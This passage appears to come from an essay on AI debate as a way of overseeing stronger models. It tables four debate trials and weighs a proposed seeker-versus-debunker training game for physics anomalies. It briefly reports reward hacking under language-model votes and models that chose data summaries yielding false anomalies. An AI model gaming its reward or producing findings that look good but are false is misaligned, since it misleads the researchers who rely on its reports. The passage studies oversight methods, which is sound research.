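The trials differ in who knew the truth, what the judge could do about a disputed claim, and whether the agents learned from playing.

| Trial | Who knew the truth | How a claim could be checked | How the agents learned their roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | The researchers, from test cases and puzzle solutions | The judge reasoned through the program or puzzle | From prompts |
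| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | The researchers, from an answer key | The judge reasoned through the solution | From training in both roles |
| Carro and colleagues | The researchers, from established facts | The judge read the arguments | From prompts |
| Li and colleagues on ULTRADISCOVERY | The researchers, who wrote the world's laws | The agent ran tests in the simulation | From prompts |

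In all four trials, the researchers could count the judge's mistakes because they had the answers from the start, but a laboratory following up a real anomaly doesn't have the answers in advance.

None of these trials trained both a seeker and a debunker, and none used a physical experiment. The only one that trained two opponents rewarded them based on a language model's votes. The conjecturing and skeptical agents described earlier are rewarded based on a theorem prover's results, which are more reliable than those votes but are still not physical measurements.

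The evidence supports the debunker more than the seeker. A critic can help when it knows more than the judge, and it can learn to recognise wrong answers when its reward depends on the truth. Little is known about what a seeker would learn if it were rewarded for anomalies that survive debunking. The closest evidence is discouraging, since models that were only asked to find missing physics chose the data summaries that produced false anomalies.

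Time is probably one reason the full game would be hard to test. If training takes 10,000 games and each follow-up takes a week, as for channel 412, one detector would need about 192 years. If each follow-up takes a second, it would need less than three hours. A first trial would therefore have to use a very fast experiment, such as measurements on an electronic circuit or a simulation with planted faults. The circuit would be better because it can go wrong in ways that nobody programmed.
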